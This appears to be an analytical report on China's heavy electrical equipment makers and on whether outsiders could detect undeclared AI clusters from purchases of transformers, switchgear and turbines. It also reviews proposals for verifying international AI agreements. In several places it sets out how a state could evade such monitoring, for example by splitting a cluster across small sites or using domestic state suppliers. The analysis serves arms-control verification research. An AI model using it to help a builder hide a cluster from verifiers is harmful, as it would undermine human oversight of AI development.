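# China's heavy electrical equipment industry and the monitoring of AI clusters it can build without foreign suppliers

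## What an AI cluster needs from the electrical industry, and why outsiders watch purchases

An AI cluster is a large group of AI chips networked together at one site, along with the buildings, power and cooling that serve them. The chips are new technology, but most of the rest comes from the heavy electrical industry, which has supplied power stations, factories and cities for more than a century. Chinese factories make most of the heavy electrical equipment that a large cluster needs.

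If states agree to limit or report large AI projects, each will want to know whether another has an undeclared cluster, meaning one that a state or company hides from those entitled to know about it. One way to look for such clusters is procurement-based monitoring, which uses suppliers' records, tenders or trade data to infer what a country is building from the equipment that builders order. This works best when some of the suppliers are outside the country being monitored. If all of them are inside it, outsiders depend on domestic signals, the traces of construction or operation that they can observe without a foreign supplier's help.

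### From the grid to the racks

A cluster's electrical size can be given as IT power, which is the electricity its computing hardware draws, or as facility power, which is the draw of the whole site, including cooling and losses. Facility power is typically 1.3 times IT power, according to *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing. A 100 MW site therefore runs about 77 MW of computing hardware. The ratio varies with the operator and the climate. In its *Methodology*, Epoch AI assumes a ratio of 1.2 at peak for the largest cloud companies, such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 for others.

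A 100 MW site draws about as much power as 75,000 homes, according to the Institute for Progress, an American policy group. For the leading companies, 1 GW is now the more relevant size. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the highest IT power at any single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024.

Power reaches a cluster at high voltage and is lowered in steps, as close to the load as is practical. Each step needs its own transformers and breakers, which is why there is so much equipment between the grid and a chip. High voltage reduces the current needed to deliver the same power, and the current heats the cable. The power on a three-phase line equals √3 times the voltage times the current, so 1 GW needs about 2,600 amperes at 220,000 volts, a common transmission voltage in China. It needs about 58,000 amperes at 10,000 volts, and would need 1.4 million at the 400 volts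 of ordinary building equipment.

Most of the voltage reduction happens in a substation at the edge of the site, where large transformers bring the grid voltage down to 10,000 or 35,000 volts. A transformer's rating, in megavolt-amperes (MVA), is roughly the number of megawatts it can deliver. A 100 MW site needs at least 100 MVA, but builders usually install more because a large transformer can take many months to replace. If they install two 100 MVA units, either can carry the whole site. The substation also contains switchgear, the breakers and switches that connect, isolate and protect high-voltage circuits. A breaker must interrupt a short-circuit current many times larger than the normal load within a few hundredths of a second, which makes the highest-voltage types hard to build.

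Cables then run to distribution transformers beside the computer halls, which bring the voltage down to about 400 volts. Uninterruptible power supplies, which are cabinets of electronics and batteries, sit between the transformers and the racks and carry the load for a few minutes at most while the backup generators start. These generators usually burn diesel, and Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* cites a data center in Anthropic's Project Rainier with plans for 238 of them. Backup capacity often matches a site's peak load, but Epoch AI finds that the largest AI sites increasingly install much less, so a count of generators is a safer guide to a site's minimum load than to its total. Some sites also generate their own main power supply. The plan for OpenAI's Stargate site at Abilene, Texas, began with gas turbines on the site and added grid power later. A builder who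 does this can delay ordering a large substation.

At the end of the chain, a standard Nvidia rack of 72 AI chips draws more than 100 kW, while racks in data centers without AI commonly draw about 10 kW.

### From the racks to the outside air

Nearly all the electricity that enters a rack becomes heat, and at 100 kW per rack, air cannot remove it fast enough. Liquid coolant therefore flows through metal plates mounted on the chips, leaves the rack, and passes its heat to a separate water loop. Builders commonly cool that loop with one of two types of chiller, both of which work like refrigerators. A water-cooled chiller moves the heat to an outer water loop that runs through a cooling tower, where some of the water evaporates. An air-cooled chiller uses fans to draw outside air over its coils and consumes far less water.

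The cooling plant has to remove somewhat more heat than the IT power, because power supplies and lighting also give off heat, but less than the full facility power. For a 100 MW site, this is between 77 and 100 MW. Epoch AI estimated that seven cooling towers at a Google building in Omaha had a capacity of 210 MW, or 30 MW each, which almost exactly matched a permit document. A 100 MW site would need three or four such towers.

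| Equipment | Function | Site of 100 MW | Site of 1 GW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main transformers | Bring grid voltage down to 10 or 35 kV | 100 MVA, or 200 with a full spare | 1,000 MVA, or 1,250 with one spare unit in five |
| High-voltage switchgear | Connects and protects lines and transformers | About five breakers | A dozen or more |
| Distribution transformers (2.5 MVA each) | Bring the voltage down to about 400 V | 40 | 400 |
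| Uninterruptible supplies | Hold the computing load until generators start | 77 MW | 770 MW |
| Diesel generators (2.5 MW each) | Replace the grid in an outage | Up to 40 | Up to 400 |
| Racks (100 kW each) | Hold the chips | 770 | 7,700 |
| Cooling towers (30 MW each) | Release heat outdoors | 3 or 4 | 26 to 34 |

These counts are calculated from common unit sizes and real designs differ, but they show the rough scale of the paper trail. Epoch AI assumes that buildings, land and utility works cost $12 billion per gigawatt of IT power, excluding computing hardware. On that basis, the builder of a 1 GW site would spend about $9 billion with contractors and equipment makers at American prices, and the builder of a 100 MW site about $900 million.

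### How an order becomes evidence

An order for a transformer proves very little by itself. To find an undeclared cluster from an order, an analyst has to see the order, identify the buyer and the site, estimate the capacity, and rule out other uses. If each of these steps has an independent 80 percent chance of success, the analyst finds a given cluster only 41 percent of the time.

The most obvious way foreign suppliers help with monitoring is by letting outsiders see equipment orders. The manufacturer records the sale, its government can demand a report, and customs records the export's value, weight and destination. A main transformer for a 100 MW site weighs well over a hundred tonnes, so it will not cross a border unnoticed. An order between two Chinese companies produces similar records, but only Chinese companies and officials can see them unless someone publishes a tender or an annual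 report.

The buyer named on the contract may be a trading company, a construction contractor or the local grid operator, which hides the end customer from someone who reads only trade data. The site is harder to hide from the manufacturer, which has to plan a route there for a very heavy load, send engineers to install and test the unit, and honor the warranty on it. A supplier's staff may therefore know more about the site than its sales records show.

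Every transformer has its rating on a plate, but spare equipment makes it hard to estimate a site's load from those ratings. A 200 MVA substation might serve a 200 MW load with no spare capacity, or a 100 MW load with full backup. If the ratio of facility power to IT power could also be anywhere from 1.2 to 1.4, the computing hardware could draw between 71 and 167 MW. The supplier can often narrow this range, because its engineers have seen the wiring diagram and know which units are in reserve.

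Ruling out other uses is the hardest part, because one cluster's share must stand out against the base rate, the ordinary volume of equipment or electricity. Suppose a country orders 1,000 large transformers in a year and one is for an undeclared cluster. A test that catches that order nine times in ten, and wrongly flags one ordinary order in twenty, would produce about 50 false alarms and probably one true one, so fewer than one in fifty flagged orders would lead to the cluster. These numbers are invented, but the same difficulty will arise with any plausible numbers for a country with a large industrial base.

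An analyst can identify an AI cluster more reliably by looking at several kinds of equipment together. A 100 MVA transformer could serve a factory or a city district, but the same transformer with forty diesel generators and a large chiller plant suggests a data center. Liquid cooling for 100 kW racks suggests AI, since data centers with much lower power densities can use fans and air conditioners. A supplier may also know what kind of load the customer described. Aluminum smelters and arc furnaces need specially designed transformers, so an order for a standard type makes those uses less likely.

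Purchase data can also reveal a cluster earlier than satellite images can. Among the large American sites that Epoch AI tracked in 2025, the time from the start of construction to 1 GW of facility power ranged from 1 to 3.6 years. Builders have to order the main transformers early in that period or before it. Satellites can show the equipment only once it is on the site, and in China they may not show it even then, because the substation is often indoors.

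### What the verification proposals say

Researchers who design checks for AI agreements rely mainly on tracking chips and say little about suppliers of other equipment. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) gives an early list of ten methods, five of which need little or no access from the suspected country. Two of the five concern purchases. Customs analysts would look for unexplained movements of critical hardware, equipment or raw materials, such as a surge in imports of high-performance chips beyond the needs of a region's declared sites. Banks would flag large or unusual purchases of specialized AI hardware. The paper also lists ways to evade each method, including local chip manufacture and the use of older chips against customs analysis, and shell corporations against financial intelligence. Advanced chips are difficult to make locally,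 but transformers used in China are normally made there, so even a builder with nothing to hide would buy them locally.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) likewise suggests gathering financial intelligence on purchases of raw materials, chips and other data center components. Scher and Thiergart consider this feasible within a year, given political will on the scale of the American response to the attacks of September 11, 2001.

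*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) contains the most direct statement about suppliers, in two sentences. It says that suppliers' public statements and privately disclosed documentation could help reveal hidden AI data centers, and that data centers have many specialized components besides AI chips. The passage does not distinguish between foreign suppliers and suppliers in the country under inspection.

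Baker and colleagues list this idea among 15 supplementary mechanisms, alongside satellite images and open-source information. Their six main layers of verification rely on security features in the chips, devices attached to the chips, and people who might disclose a violation. They call a mechanism supplementary if it cannot complete any of the tasks of verification, or if there is a clear way to evade it even when inspectors implement it well. Supplements still have some value, they argue, because evading one may expose the builder in another way. For example, a state that put a data center under water to hide it from satellites might have to hire one of the few companies with experience of such work, whose employees could reveal the project. This argument depends on the contractor being rare, whereas the builder of an ordinary 100 MW substation in China can choose from many domestic firms.

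*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) proposes a draft treaty that would halt progress toward AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. The treaty's definition of AI hardware covers power supplies and cooling equipment as well as chips, but the duty to register equipment and give notice of transfers applies to chips. It is unclear whether "power supplies" includes transformers outside a server or just the units inside it. The plan for supply chain tracking names chip makers such as Nvidia and Huawei and server vendors such as Dell and Lenovo, but no maker of transformers, generators or chillers.

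The proposals differ more clearly on electricity. Wasil and colleagues thought that energy data, from espionage or devices that measure grid activity, could give a rough estimate of a site's computation, though perhaps it would reveal only large violations. A builder could respond by masking its electricity consumption or placing the data center in a power plant. Baker and colleagues prefer to account for chips because electricity has so many other uses.

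Scher and Thiergart calculate that a site with 5,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips needs about 6 MW, similar to the demand of 5,500 American homes. About 500 data centers worldwide already have more than 10 MW. The 6 MW figure appears to cover only the servers. Applying the factor of 1.3 raises it to about 8 MW, which is still too little to attract attention. Chip performance per watt also improves about 1.6-fold a year, so after three years the same computation would need about a quarter of the power.

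Small sites matter because a state could connect them. Scher and Thiergart describe a training run on 100,000 chips split evenly among twenty data centers, and argue that a 30 percent higher cost would not deter a government determined to cheat. The split would also defeat purchase monitoring. One site with 100,000 H100s needs roughly 170 MW with cooling, and therefore a large substation, whereas each of the twenty smaller sites needs transformers of a size that a factory might order.

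How large a hidden site must be before outsiders can find it is a matter of judgment. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought that a search for data centers might work above 50,000 chips. Scher and colleagues were more confident in their 2025 draft treaty. They described sites with 100,000 H100-equivalents (computing capacity in units of one H100) as easy to find and sites with 10,000 as probably also relatively easy, but were unsure about sites with 1,000. For international verification, they rate power monitoring as very useful at 10,000 H100-equivalents and above but give it no credit at 1,000 or below, whereas supply chain tracking keeps its top rating down to clusters of 16. They also suggest that inspectors might visit every aluminum smelter to check that nobody has converted it into a data center. Such visits would be more reliable than any inference from purchases, but they require a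 treaty that lets inspectors in.

Watching electrical equipment purchases is most useful where chip tracking has gaps, and the gaps in China are large. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have already brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into the country, and note that China has an emerging chip supply chain of its own. Smuggled and domestic chips need as much power and cooling as legally imported ones, so equipment purchases could provide a separate check if outsiders could see them.

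### Three levels of self-sufficiency

Whether outsiders can monitor AI clusters through purchases depends on the country's self-sufficiency, its ability to build without buying from abroad. A country can do its own final assembly but still need foreign critical components, or foreign expertise in design and service. Each kind of dependence leaves different evidence.

If a country still imports finished equipment, an outsider may be able to trace a whole unit, with its rating, from the factory to an address. Procurement-based monitoring assumes such imports. Tracing is less certain when a foreign company makes the equipment at a factory in China. The order crosses no border, and although the head office may have a copy, Chinese law may forbid the company to share it with a foreign government.

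Even when domestic factories assemble the equipment, foreign firms may sell them critical components. For example, a transformer maker might import its tap changers, the switches that adjust the voltage while the transformer is under load. The supplier then knows how many the factory buys and perhaps for what ratings, but it doesn't need to know where the finished transformers go. An outsider could use these sales to notice an unusual rise in national production, but not to find a site to inspect. Stockpiling makes even the rise in production harder to detect, because a factory can buy components years before it uses them.

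Dependence on foreign design and service know-how is the easiest kind to overlook, because little or nothing passes through customs. A Chinese manufacturer may build a machine under a foreign license, or an operator may need foreign engineers for a major overhaul. A foreign licensor learns about the product line but seldom about individual customers. Service work reveals much more, because engineers who repair a turbine or a chiller learn where it is, how hard it has been running and often what it supplies, sometimes years after a purchase that no outsider noticed. This source of information lasts until domestic engineers can do the same work.

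Which of the three levels applies can vary between items at the same site. A builder might buy transformers entirely at home and still need foreign parts for the backup generators. One link to a foreign supplier may be enough for an outsider to find the site, provided that the link can be traced to an address.

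## Transformers and switchgear: TBEA, China XD and their competitors

Transformers and switchgear are among the first things that the builder of a large cluster has to order. In China, these purchases are also among the least likely to appear in a foreign company's records, because Chinese factories have for decades made the types that such a site needs. The remaining questions are whether those factories still depend on foreign parts, how much one cluster's order would stand out from their normal business, and how much they publish about their orders.

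### From state factories to ultra-high-voltage lines

The industry began with state factories. In the 1950s, the government built a group of electrical works in Xi'an with Soviet help, and other state factories made transformers in Shenyang and Baoding. The Xi'an works later became China XD, now one of the country's leading makers. According to China XD's *2025 Annual Report* (2026), the company supplied equipment for China's first power lines at voltages from 330 to 1,100 kV, and for the Three Gorges dam.

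Chinese manufacturers acquired foreign designs through large grid projects. Around the turn of the century, ABB and Siemens supplied equipment for the direct-current lines that carry Three Gorges power to the coast, under contracts that required them to pass technology to Chinese factories. State companies ran almost the whole grid, so a foreign maker that refused such terms would have found few other customers in China.

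The grid companies then turned to ultra-high-voltage lines, which carry power from the north and west to the coastal cities. TBEA, the other leading Chinese maker, defines ultra-high voltage in its *2025 Annual Report* as at least 1,000 kV for alternating current and 800 kV for direct current. The first alternating-current line of this kind entered service in 2009. *Power Equipment Manufacturing Industry of China*, a review of the decade to 2025 by Sun, Lü and colleagues, counts 22 alternating-current and 20 direct-current projects in operation. The direct-current projects have a combined capacity of 160 GW.

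Sun and colleagues also describe how the makers learned to build the equipment. State Grid, the larger of the two main grid companies, set the requirements. China XD and the Baoding factory led the development, and universities worked on materials and theory. More than 200 organizations took part. Each new line tested the equipment, and the makers used the results in the next design. The state also supported insurance for the first units of a new type, which made buying them less risky for grid companies.

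According to one review, ABB and Siemens dominated the top of the market before 2015, and Chinese makers supplied less than 30 percent of core ultra-high-voltage equipment, such as converter valves and direct-current bushings. The Chinese share is now above 95 percent. These figures are approximate at best, since the same review puts the domestic share of converter valves at 100 percent in one place and the Chinese makers' market share at just over 85 percent in another.

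The difference matters little for AI clusters, which do not use this equipment. A 220 kV transformer belongs to what TBEA calls the high-voltage class, from 110 to 220 kV, which is two classes below ultra-high voltage. A factory that can build a 1,000 kV transformer can also build a 220 kV one. The remaining imports that Chinese engineers worry about are mostly for the most demanding grid projects, so a cluster's builder would need less from abroad than one might infer from them.

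### The main manufacturers

TBEA is based in Changji, in Xinjiang. It says it was founded in 1993 and listed in Shanghai in 1997, and that it makes oil-filled and dry transformers at every voltage. Its largest shareholder is a private company, Xinjiang TBEA Group. TBEA also produces polysilicon for solar panels, aluminum materials and coal-based chemicals, and operates more than 4 GW of its own wind and solar plants.

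TBEA's group accounts are a poor guide to its transformer business because they also cover polysilicon, power generation and gold. A broker's note, *US$2 Billion of International Product Contracts in 2025* (2026), puts the group's 2025 revenue at 97.3 billion yuan, slightly less than the year before, and its net profit at 5.95 billion yuan, up 44 percent. TBEA halved its polysilicon output that year because of low prices, while its electrical equipment, power generation and gold businesses grew. Group revenue could therefore stay flat even if transformer sales rose sharply. TBEA plans revenue of 110 billion yuan for 2026.

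China XD is smaller than TBEA but more specialized. It belongs to China Electrical Equipment Group, a holding company under the central government. In 2025 it had revenue of 23.8 billion yuan, up 7 percent, and net profit of 1.27 billion yuan, up 20 percent. Transformers brought in 10.1 billion yuan and switchgear 8.7 billion. Its main transformer factories are in Xi'an, Changzhou and Jinan. It also makes bushings, insulators, surge arresters, capacitors and converter valves, so a customer could buy nearly everything in a high-voltage substation from it.

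China XD also publishes its physical output, which is more useful to an outsider than revenue. In 2025 it made transformers totaling 234,100 MVA, 25 percent more than in 2024. Its output of high-voltage switchgear rose 35 percent to 15,003 units, a count that mixes single devices with complete bays. A 1 GW cluster would need a dozen breakers or a few more, about 0.1 percent of that output.

Pinggao, in Henan province, belongs to the same state group and specializes in high-voltage switchgear. It set aside 392 million yuan in dividends for 2024, according to its *2024 Annual Report* (2025). Sieyuan, a private company in Shanghai, sells switchgear, transformers and other substation equipment to grid companies and industrial customers. The Baoding factory's listed company, Tianwei Baobian, makes little besides transformers. Its controlling shareholder at the end of 2024 was China South Industries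 Group, a state arms maker, according to Baobian's *Notes to the 2024 Financial Statements* (2025). Baobian's *2024 Annual Report* (2025) gives a loss of 81 million yuan for the parent company, although demand for transformers was strong that year.

A builder can therefore choose between state and private suppliers, and between large groups and specialists. State makers would be the natural choice for a secret project, because the government can instruct their managers. An arms group may also have more experience with confidential orders than an ordinary manufacturer.

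### Does China have 60 percent of world capacity?

Chinese officials and newspapers often say that China has about 60 percent of the world's transformer manufacturing capacity, but the figure is hard to trace. *Role as transformer producer enhanced* (Zheng, 2026) credits it to the International Energy Agency, while *China Logs Record Transformer Exports Driven by AI Computing Boom* (Pan, 2026) attributes it to Cai Yiqing of the China Electricity Council, an industry association. Pan gives it as China's share of transformer production, but *Mainland Transformer Orders Run to the End of 2027*, from the Taiwanese news site udn, quotes Cai as speaking of capacity. CCTV News's *Chinese Power Equipment Goes Abroad* repeated the figure in December 2026. None of these accounts specifies whether the share is measured in units, kVA or money, or which sizes of transformer it includes.

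The best-documented count, *Quantifying global power transformer demand and supply amid accelerated grid modernization* (Christoffersen, 2025), gives a much lower share. Christoffersen, an analyst at the research company Rystad Energy, examined 324 plants belonging to 196 manufacturers in 51 countries, using shipping records, tender results, manufacturing licenses, buyers' lists of approved suppliers and satellite images of factories. In this count, Asia had nearly 60 percent of world capacity and China had about 30 percent.

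Differences in transformer size probably explain part of the gap between the 30 and 60 percent figures. Christoffersen counts only transformers above 10 MVA, while China has about 3,000 transformer companies, according to udn, and most of them must make smaller products. A count that included distribution transformers could give China a larger share. The survey of 196 manufacturers may also have missed some Chinese plants. For the main transformers of a large cluster, however, 30 percent is the only share with a published method, and the 60 percent claim is unverified.

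The reported output of 300 billion yuan is somewhat better supported. Xinhua's *China's transformer output exceeds 300b yuan in 2025* (2026) cites estimates by industry associations and converts the sum to $43.5 billion. The same estimates put China's share of world capacity only at "more than half". Zheng puts the world market at $103 billion, without giving a year, which would make China's share 42 percent by value. Its share by volume would be higher, because Chinese transformers are cheaper than Western ones. The 300 billion yuan figure is therefore plausible, and it fits a share of around half better than one of 60 percent.

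For monitoring, how much of the output stays in China matters more than China's share of the world total. Customs recorded transformer exports of 64.6 billion yuan in 2025, a record, but nearly four-fifths of the output by value still went to Chinese customers. Christoffersen finds that international trade met only about 13 percent of world demand for large transformers in 2023. Foreign customs data therefore don't cover most of the world's transformers, or nearly any of those in China.

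### Which components still come from abroad

A Chinese builder can get finished transformers and breakers domestically without difficulty, so any remaining dependence on foreign suppliers must be in parts, materials or know-how. Sun and colleagues put the domestic share of the whole power equipment supply chain at more than 90 percent. The overall share could be that high even if only foreign companies made one critical part, so it helps to examine the components separately.

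| Component | Foreign makers | Chinese makers | Position in China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grain-oriented steel | Nippon Steel, POSCO | Baowu, Shougang | Domestic supply for ordinary grades; work continues on the thinnest and quietest |
| On-load tap changers | Maschinenfabrik Reinhausen, Hitachi Energy | Huaming | Domestic types now exist even for ultra-high voltage |
| Bushings | Hitachi Energy | China XD | Domestic types up to 1,100 kV direct current; some raw materials lag |
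| Paper and pressboard | Weidmann | China XD | China XD is adding a production line |
| Circuit breakers | Hitachi Energy, Siemens Energy | Pinggao, China XD, Sieyuan | Domestic types up to 1,100 kV |
| Insulation for cables of 220 kV and above | Borealis, Dow | Wanma | More than 70 percent imported |

Grain-oriented steel forms the core of a transformer. Its crystals are aligned so that the magnetic field can reverse a hundred times a second with little energy loss. Since 2016, China has charged anti-dumping duties on this steel from Japan, South Korea and the European Union, which it would hardly have done if its transformer makers had lacked a domestic source. Sun and colleagues still list thinner steel with lower losses and less noise as a goal for ultra-high-voltage transformers. With inferior steel, a cluster's transformers would only be somewhat heavier and waste slightly more power.

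China XD's purchases also suggest that Chinese mills supply its steel. The new companies among its five largest suppliers in 2025 included a silicon steel company in Wuxi, from which it bought 154 million yuan of steel, and a steel processor in Changzhou, from which it bought 107 million yuan. Neither purchase proves that a Chinese mill rolled the steel, because processors can also cut imported coils.

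The tap changer, which adjusts the transformer's voltage, is more delicate. It is the transformer's main moving part, and a bad one can destroy an expensive transformer. Germany's Maschinenfabrik Reinhausen has long been the leading maker. Sun and colleagues report that Chinese companies can now make tap changers for ultra-high-voltage transformers, and People's Daily Online's *Why Chinese transformers are in high demand globally* lists them among the critical components made in China. Neither source gives suppliers' market shares, and some Chinese buyers may well still prefer a German tap changer. A builder who wanted to avoid German models could buy a Chinese one or accept a simpler switch that only works while the transformer is off.

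Bushings are the insulated sleeves through which conductors pass into the tank. They used to be one of the clearest examples of China's dependence on foreign suppliers, mainly in direct-current equipment. In 2025 China XD developed bushings for the converter side of 200 and 400 kV direct-current transformers. Sun and colleagues report a Chinese bushing for 1,100 kV, but they also note that Chinese suppliers cannot yet provide enough of the very fine, pure powder needed for the most advanced direct-current types. An alternating-current substation for an AI cluster does not need any of these products.

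Inside the transformer tank, oil-soaked paper and pressboard separate the windings. In 2025, China XD invested in a new production line for both at a subsidiary in Liaoning province. The largest remaining gap in domestic supply is the plastic insulation around high-voltage cables. According to Sun and colleagues, China still imports more than 70 percent of this material for cables of 220 kV and above, although a domestic version is already in industrial use. Foreign chemical companies therefore still sell an essential product, but only to cable factories, and the builder can avoid needing it by bringing the power in on an overhead line, which uses bare wire.

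Circuit breakers offer the fewest opportunities to monitor clusters through foreign suppliers. Chinese makers offer gas-insulated switchgear for up to 1,100 kV that can interrupt 63,000 amperes, and Sun and colleagues report that these makers no longer import the insulating rods that move the contacts. Breakers for 220 kV are a routine product by comparison.

Foreign know-how is still present in China, mostly through foreign-owned factories. Hitachi Energy, which took over ABB's grid business, is expanding in Xi'an, Chongqing and Xiamen, according to Zheng. Pan quotes its head in China as saying the local factories rely on Chinese suppliers. If an ordinary builder bought from such a factory, as it might, employees of a foreign group would know about the order, but a builder with something to hide has no need to buy there. One foreign link is also disappearing, since China XD's board decided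 in June 2025 to dissolve its substation automation joint venture with General Electric.

A cluster's builder could get every component on the list without revealing the site's address to a foreign company. Of these components, China depends most on foreign suppliers for cable insulation, and those suppliers could at most infer that China was making more high-voltage cable. They couldn't tell whether the cable was for AI clusters, because offshore wind farms and city grids use the same material.

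### One cluster against a year's output

If an outsider did gain access to every Chinese maker's order books, whether one cluster stood out would depend partly on how much transformer capacity it needed. A cluster with 1 GW of facility power needs about 1 million kVA of transformers at each of its two voltage steps, main and distribution, or 2 million kVA in all. If one unit in five at each step is a spare, the total is 2.5 million kVA, and if every unit is duplicated, it is 4 million.

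The 300 billion yuan of national output can't be converted directly into kVA, because small transformers cost far more per kVA than large ones. Christoffersen estimates 2025 world demand for transformers above 10 MVA at 2,672 million kVA. If China makes 30 to 60 percent of that, its annual output is roughly 800 million to 1,600 million kVA. This range leaves out distribution transformers, so the shares below are, if anything, too high for the industry as a whole.

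| | No spares | One spare in five | Full duplication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main transformers (million kVA) | 1.0 | 1.25 | 2.0 |
| Distribution transformers (million kVA) | 1.0 | 1.25 | 2.0 |
| Both steps (million kVA) | 2.0 | 2.5 | 4.0 |
| Both steps, share of China XD's output | 0.9% | 1.1% | 1.7% |
| Both steps, share of national output | 0.13–0.25% | 0.16–0.31% | 0.25–0.5% |
| Main transformers, share of national output at 220 kV and above | 0.25–0.5% | 0.3–0.6% | 0.5–1% |

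A very large cluster of 1 GW would thus use at most half a percent of a year's production. Its demand would also be small compared with normal variation in output, which matters more than the share. China XD alone raised its output by about 46 million kVA in 2025, enough for 18 such clusters with one transformer in five as a spare. At the end of the year it had 11.8 million kVA of finished transformers in stock. If those had the right voltages and ratings, they could provide the main transformers for nine clusters without new production.

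By the same figures, if analysts could detect only an unexplained rise of at least 5 percent a year in national totals, hidden clusters would have to use 40 to 80 million kVA of transformers to be noticed. That is enough for 16 to 32 GW of sites. A government hiding a few clusters would be well below this level.

The cluster's transformers are easier to spot if only units of 220 kV and above are counted. The last row of the table assumes that such units make up a quarter of the national total, or 200 to 400 million kVA. At 250 MVA each, that is 800 to 1,600 transformers a year, of which the cluster would take five. An analyst could in principle look at each of them, which is impossible with distribution transformers. If the true proportion were a half, the shares in that row would be half as large.

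The test described earlier wrongly flags one ordinary order in twenty, so between 40 and 80 ordinary transformers would still need a closer look every year. Grouping the orders by destination would help. A public substation at 220 kV usually has two to four main transformers, so five for a single private customer would be unusual, although large steel and chemical works buy on a similar scale. Grouping no longer helps if the builder divides the order among TBEA, China XD and Baobian, or has the local grid company place it.

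An analyst also could not identify an undeclared data center just by knowing that a transformer was meant for computing. In 2025, high-end products for AI computing and ultra-high-voltage lines made up more than 35 percent of orders in China's transformer market, according to HK01's *AI Drives a Surge in Chinese Transformer Orders*. Many declared data centers are being built at the same time, and an undeclared one would order the same equipment. To tell them apart, the analyst would need a list of the declared sites and their ratings. Commercial records do not contain such a list, though an agreement between states might provide one.

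### Delivery times and early warning

Chinese builders can get transformers much faster than builders in the United States, so they can order them later, which leaves an observer less time to notice the order. TBEA says production usually takes three to six months, and longer for some large projects, according to udn's *Mainland Transformer Exports to Boom for Three More Years*. udn reported earlier in 2026 that delivery times in the United States had grown from 50 weeks to 127, almost two and a half years. A Foshan company that makes dry-type transformers, many of them for data centers, told Chinese television that it needed about a fifth of the time its Western competitors do. A fifth of 127 weeks is just under six months, which is within TBEA's range.

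Other sources give a smaller gap. People's Daily Online puts the usual wait for European and American transformers at 18 months to two years. Some makers outside China have also become faster. Taiwan's Tatung, for example, has cut delivery of some large transformers to nine months, according to People News's *What Will Tatung Grow On Next Year?*. Worldwide, however, an IEA survey found that waiting times for transformers and cables had almost doubled.

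TBEA's three to six months covers only production, and a customer may first have to wait for a production slot. udn reported that one factory in Jiangsu had orders until the end of 2027, and CCTV News found that many orders for data center transformers extended into 2027 or beyond. Cheng's *2026 Outlook for the Electrical Equipment Industry* describes a shortage of high-end products but ample capacity for simpler ones. A 220 kV transformer is between the two, so a private Chinese builder might wait well over six months for one.

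A government-backed project would be less likely to wait for transformers. State makers could fill its orders first and delay other customers, who would probably blame the general boom. At best, the main transformers could arrive half a year after the builder ordered them. Even the fastest large American sites took about a year to reach 1 GW, so a Chinese builder could put up most of the halls before ordering any large transformer, and satellite images might already show the halls by then.

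### What the makers publish

The leading Chinese makers are listed on stock exchanges. They publish long annual reports, announce important contracts and answer questions from investors. An outsider can learn a good deal about the industry from these disclosures, but the companies report their business in units much larger than one cluster.

An AI cluster's transformer order would be small for China XD. The company earned 10.1 billion yuan from selling 234.7 million kVA of transformers in 2025, or about 43 yuan per kVA. At that price, the main transformers for a 1 GW cluster, including one spare in every five, would cost about 54 million yuan ($7.8 million). That is 0.2 percent of the company's annual revenue and about a fiftieth of the smallest of the three major sales contracts listed in its annual report, which is worth 2.77 billion yuan.

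Customer information is similarly coarse. China XD's five largest customers accounted for 51 percent of its sales, but the company names only the two that were new to the top five in 2025. One of them, the state contractor China Energy Engineering Group, bought equipment for 1.08 billion yuan. It builds power plants, grids and other large projects for its own clients. Readers of the report could not tell if transformers for a cluster made up 5 percent of that sum.

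Companies' answers to investors and journalists are more up to date but hardly more specific. Along with its statement about production times, TBEA reported that it had sold $621 million of transformers and other equipment abroad in the first quarter of 2026, but it did not name the buyers. Smaller companies sometimes reveal more, because a modest order is important to them. Ankao, a Chinese maker of power equipment, announced a $9 million order from the United States and explained that its products go to data center operators that serve Microsoft and other technology companies. The main transformers for a 1 GW cluster cost about $9 million in China, so a small maker might publicize an order for them unless the customer asked it not to, as a builder with something to hide certainly would.

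Annual reports are more informative about capacity. In 2025 China XD spent 1.54 billion yuan on twelve major projects, including an industrial base in Xi'an, more production of ultra-high-voltage transformers in Changzhou and a line for large special transformers in Chengdu. From these projects and the output figures, a foreign analyst can track how much equipment the company could deliver, but not which customers would receive it.

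### What State Grid's awards reveal

State Grid buys equipment through tenders in numbered batches, and winning companies report the larger awards to their shareholders. China XD reported a 2.98 billion yuan award from the sixty-fourth batch of 2025 (ultra-high-voltage projects, fourth equipment tender) and had delivered 5 million yuan's worth by the end of that year. It also reported a 4.74 billion yuan award from the thirty-third batch of 2023, which it completed in 2025, delivering 1.3 billion yuan's worth that year.

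Such an entry gives the winner, the buyer, the type of project and the progress of delivery. It also shows that grid orders can take about two years to complete, far longer than it takes to build a transformer, because deliveries follow the construction schedule. It does not include the number of transformers, their ratings, the names of the substations or any location. To connect the award to a load, an analyst would have to find the individual projects in other documents, such as planning approvals or local news.

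Even complete tender records would cover only what State Grid buys for itself. In China, a large industrial customer usually owns the substation on its site and orders the transformers directly or through a contractor. The owner may publish its own tender, as some builders in Xinjiang have done, but a private owner can also order from a manufacturer without one. State Grid's purchases provide only indirect evidence of a cluster, when the company has to strengthen the public grid nearby.

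News reports sometimes link new grid equipment to declared computing projects. In early 2026, udn reported that a new 220 kV project called Gaocun had entered service in connection with the computing center at Wuhu in Anhui province, one of China's national computing hubs. State Grid would need the same equipment for an undeclared cluster, but it could describe the work as reinforcement for a growing district or an industrial park. An observer could check the other details of such a report against the equipment, but not the stated purpose.

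## Turbines: Dongfang Electric, Harbin Electric and Shanghai Electric

The builder of an AI cluster on the public grid orders transformers and switchgear but no turbines, because the cluster draws power from shared plants. A builder who wanted to avoid a grid connection, or could not get one in time, would also have to order generating equipment. Turbines are large and expensive, and for a long time China could not make the best gas turbines without foreign designs, so an outsider might learn more from turbine orders than from transformer orders.

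Three state-controlled groups make most of China's large turbines. Dongfang Electric has its head office in Chengdu and its turbine factory in nearby Deyang. Harbin Electric grew out of the boiler, generator and turbine works in the northeastern city of Harbin. Shanghai Electric is the largest of the three and the least specialized. Its 2025 revenue was 126.7 billion yuan, according to its *Annual Report 2025*, compared with 78.6 billion for Dongfang and 45.7 billion for Harbin. All three make steam turbines without foreign help, but each started from a foreign partner's design for gas turbines.

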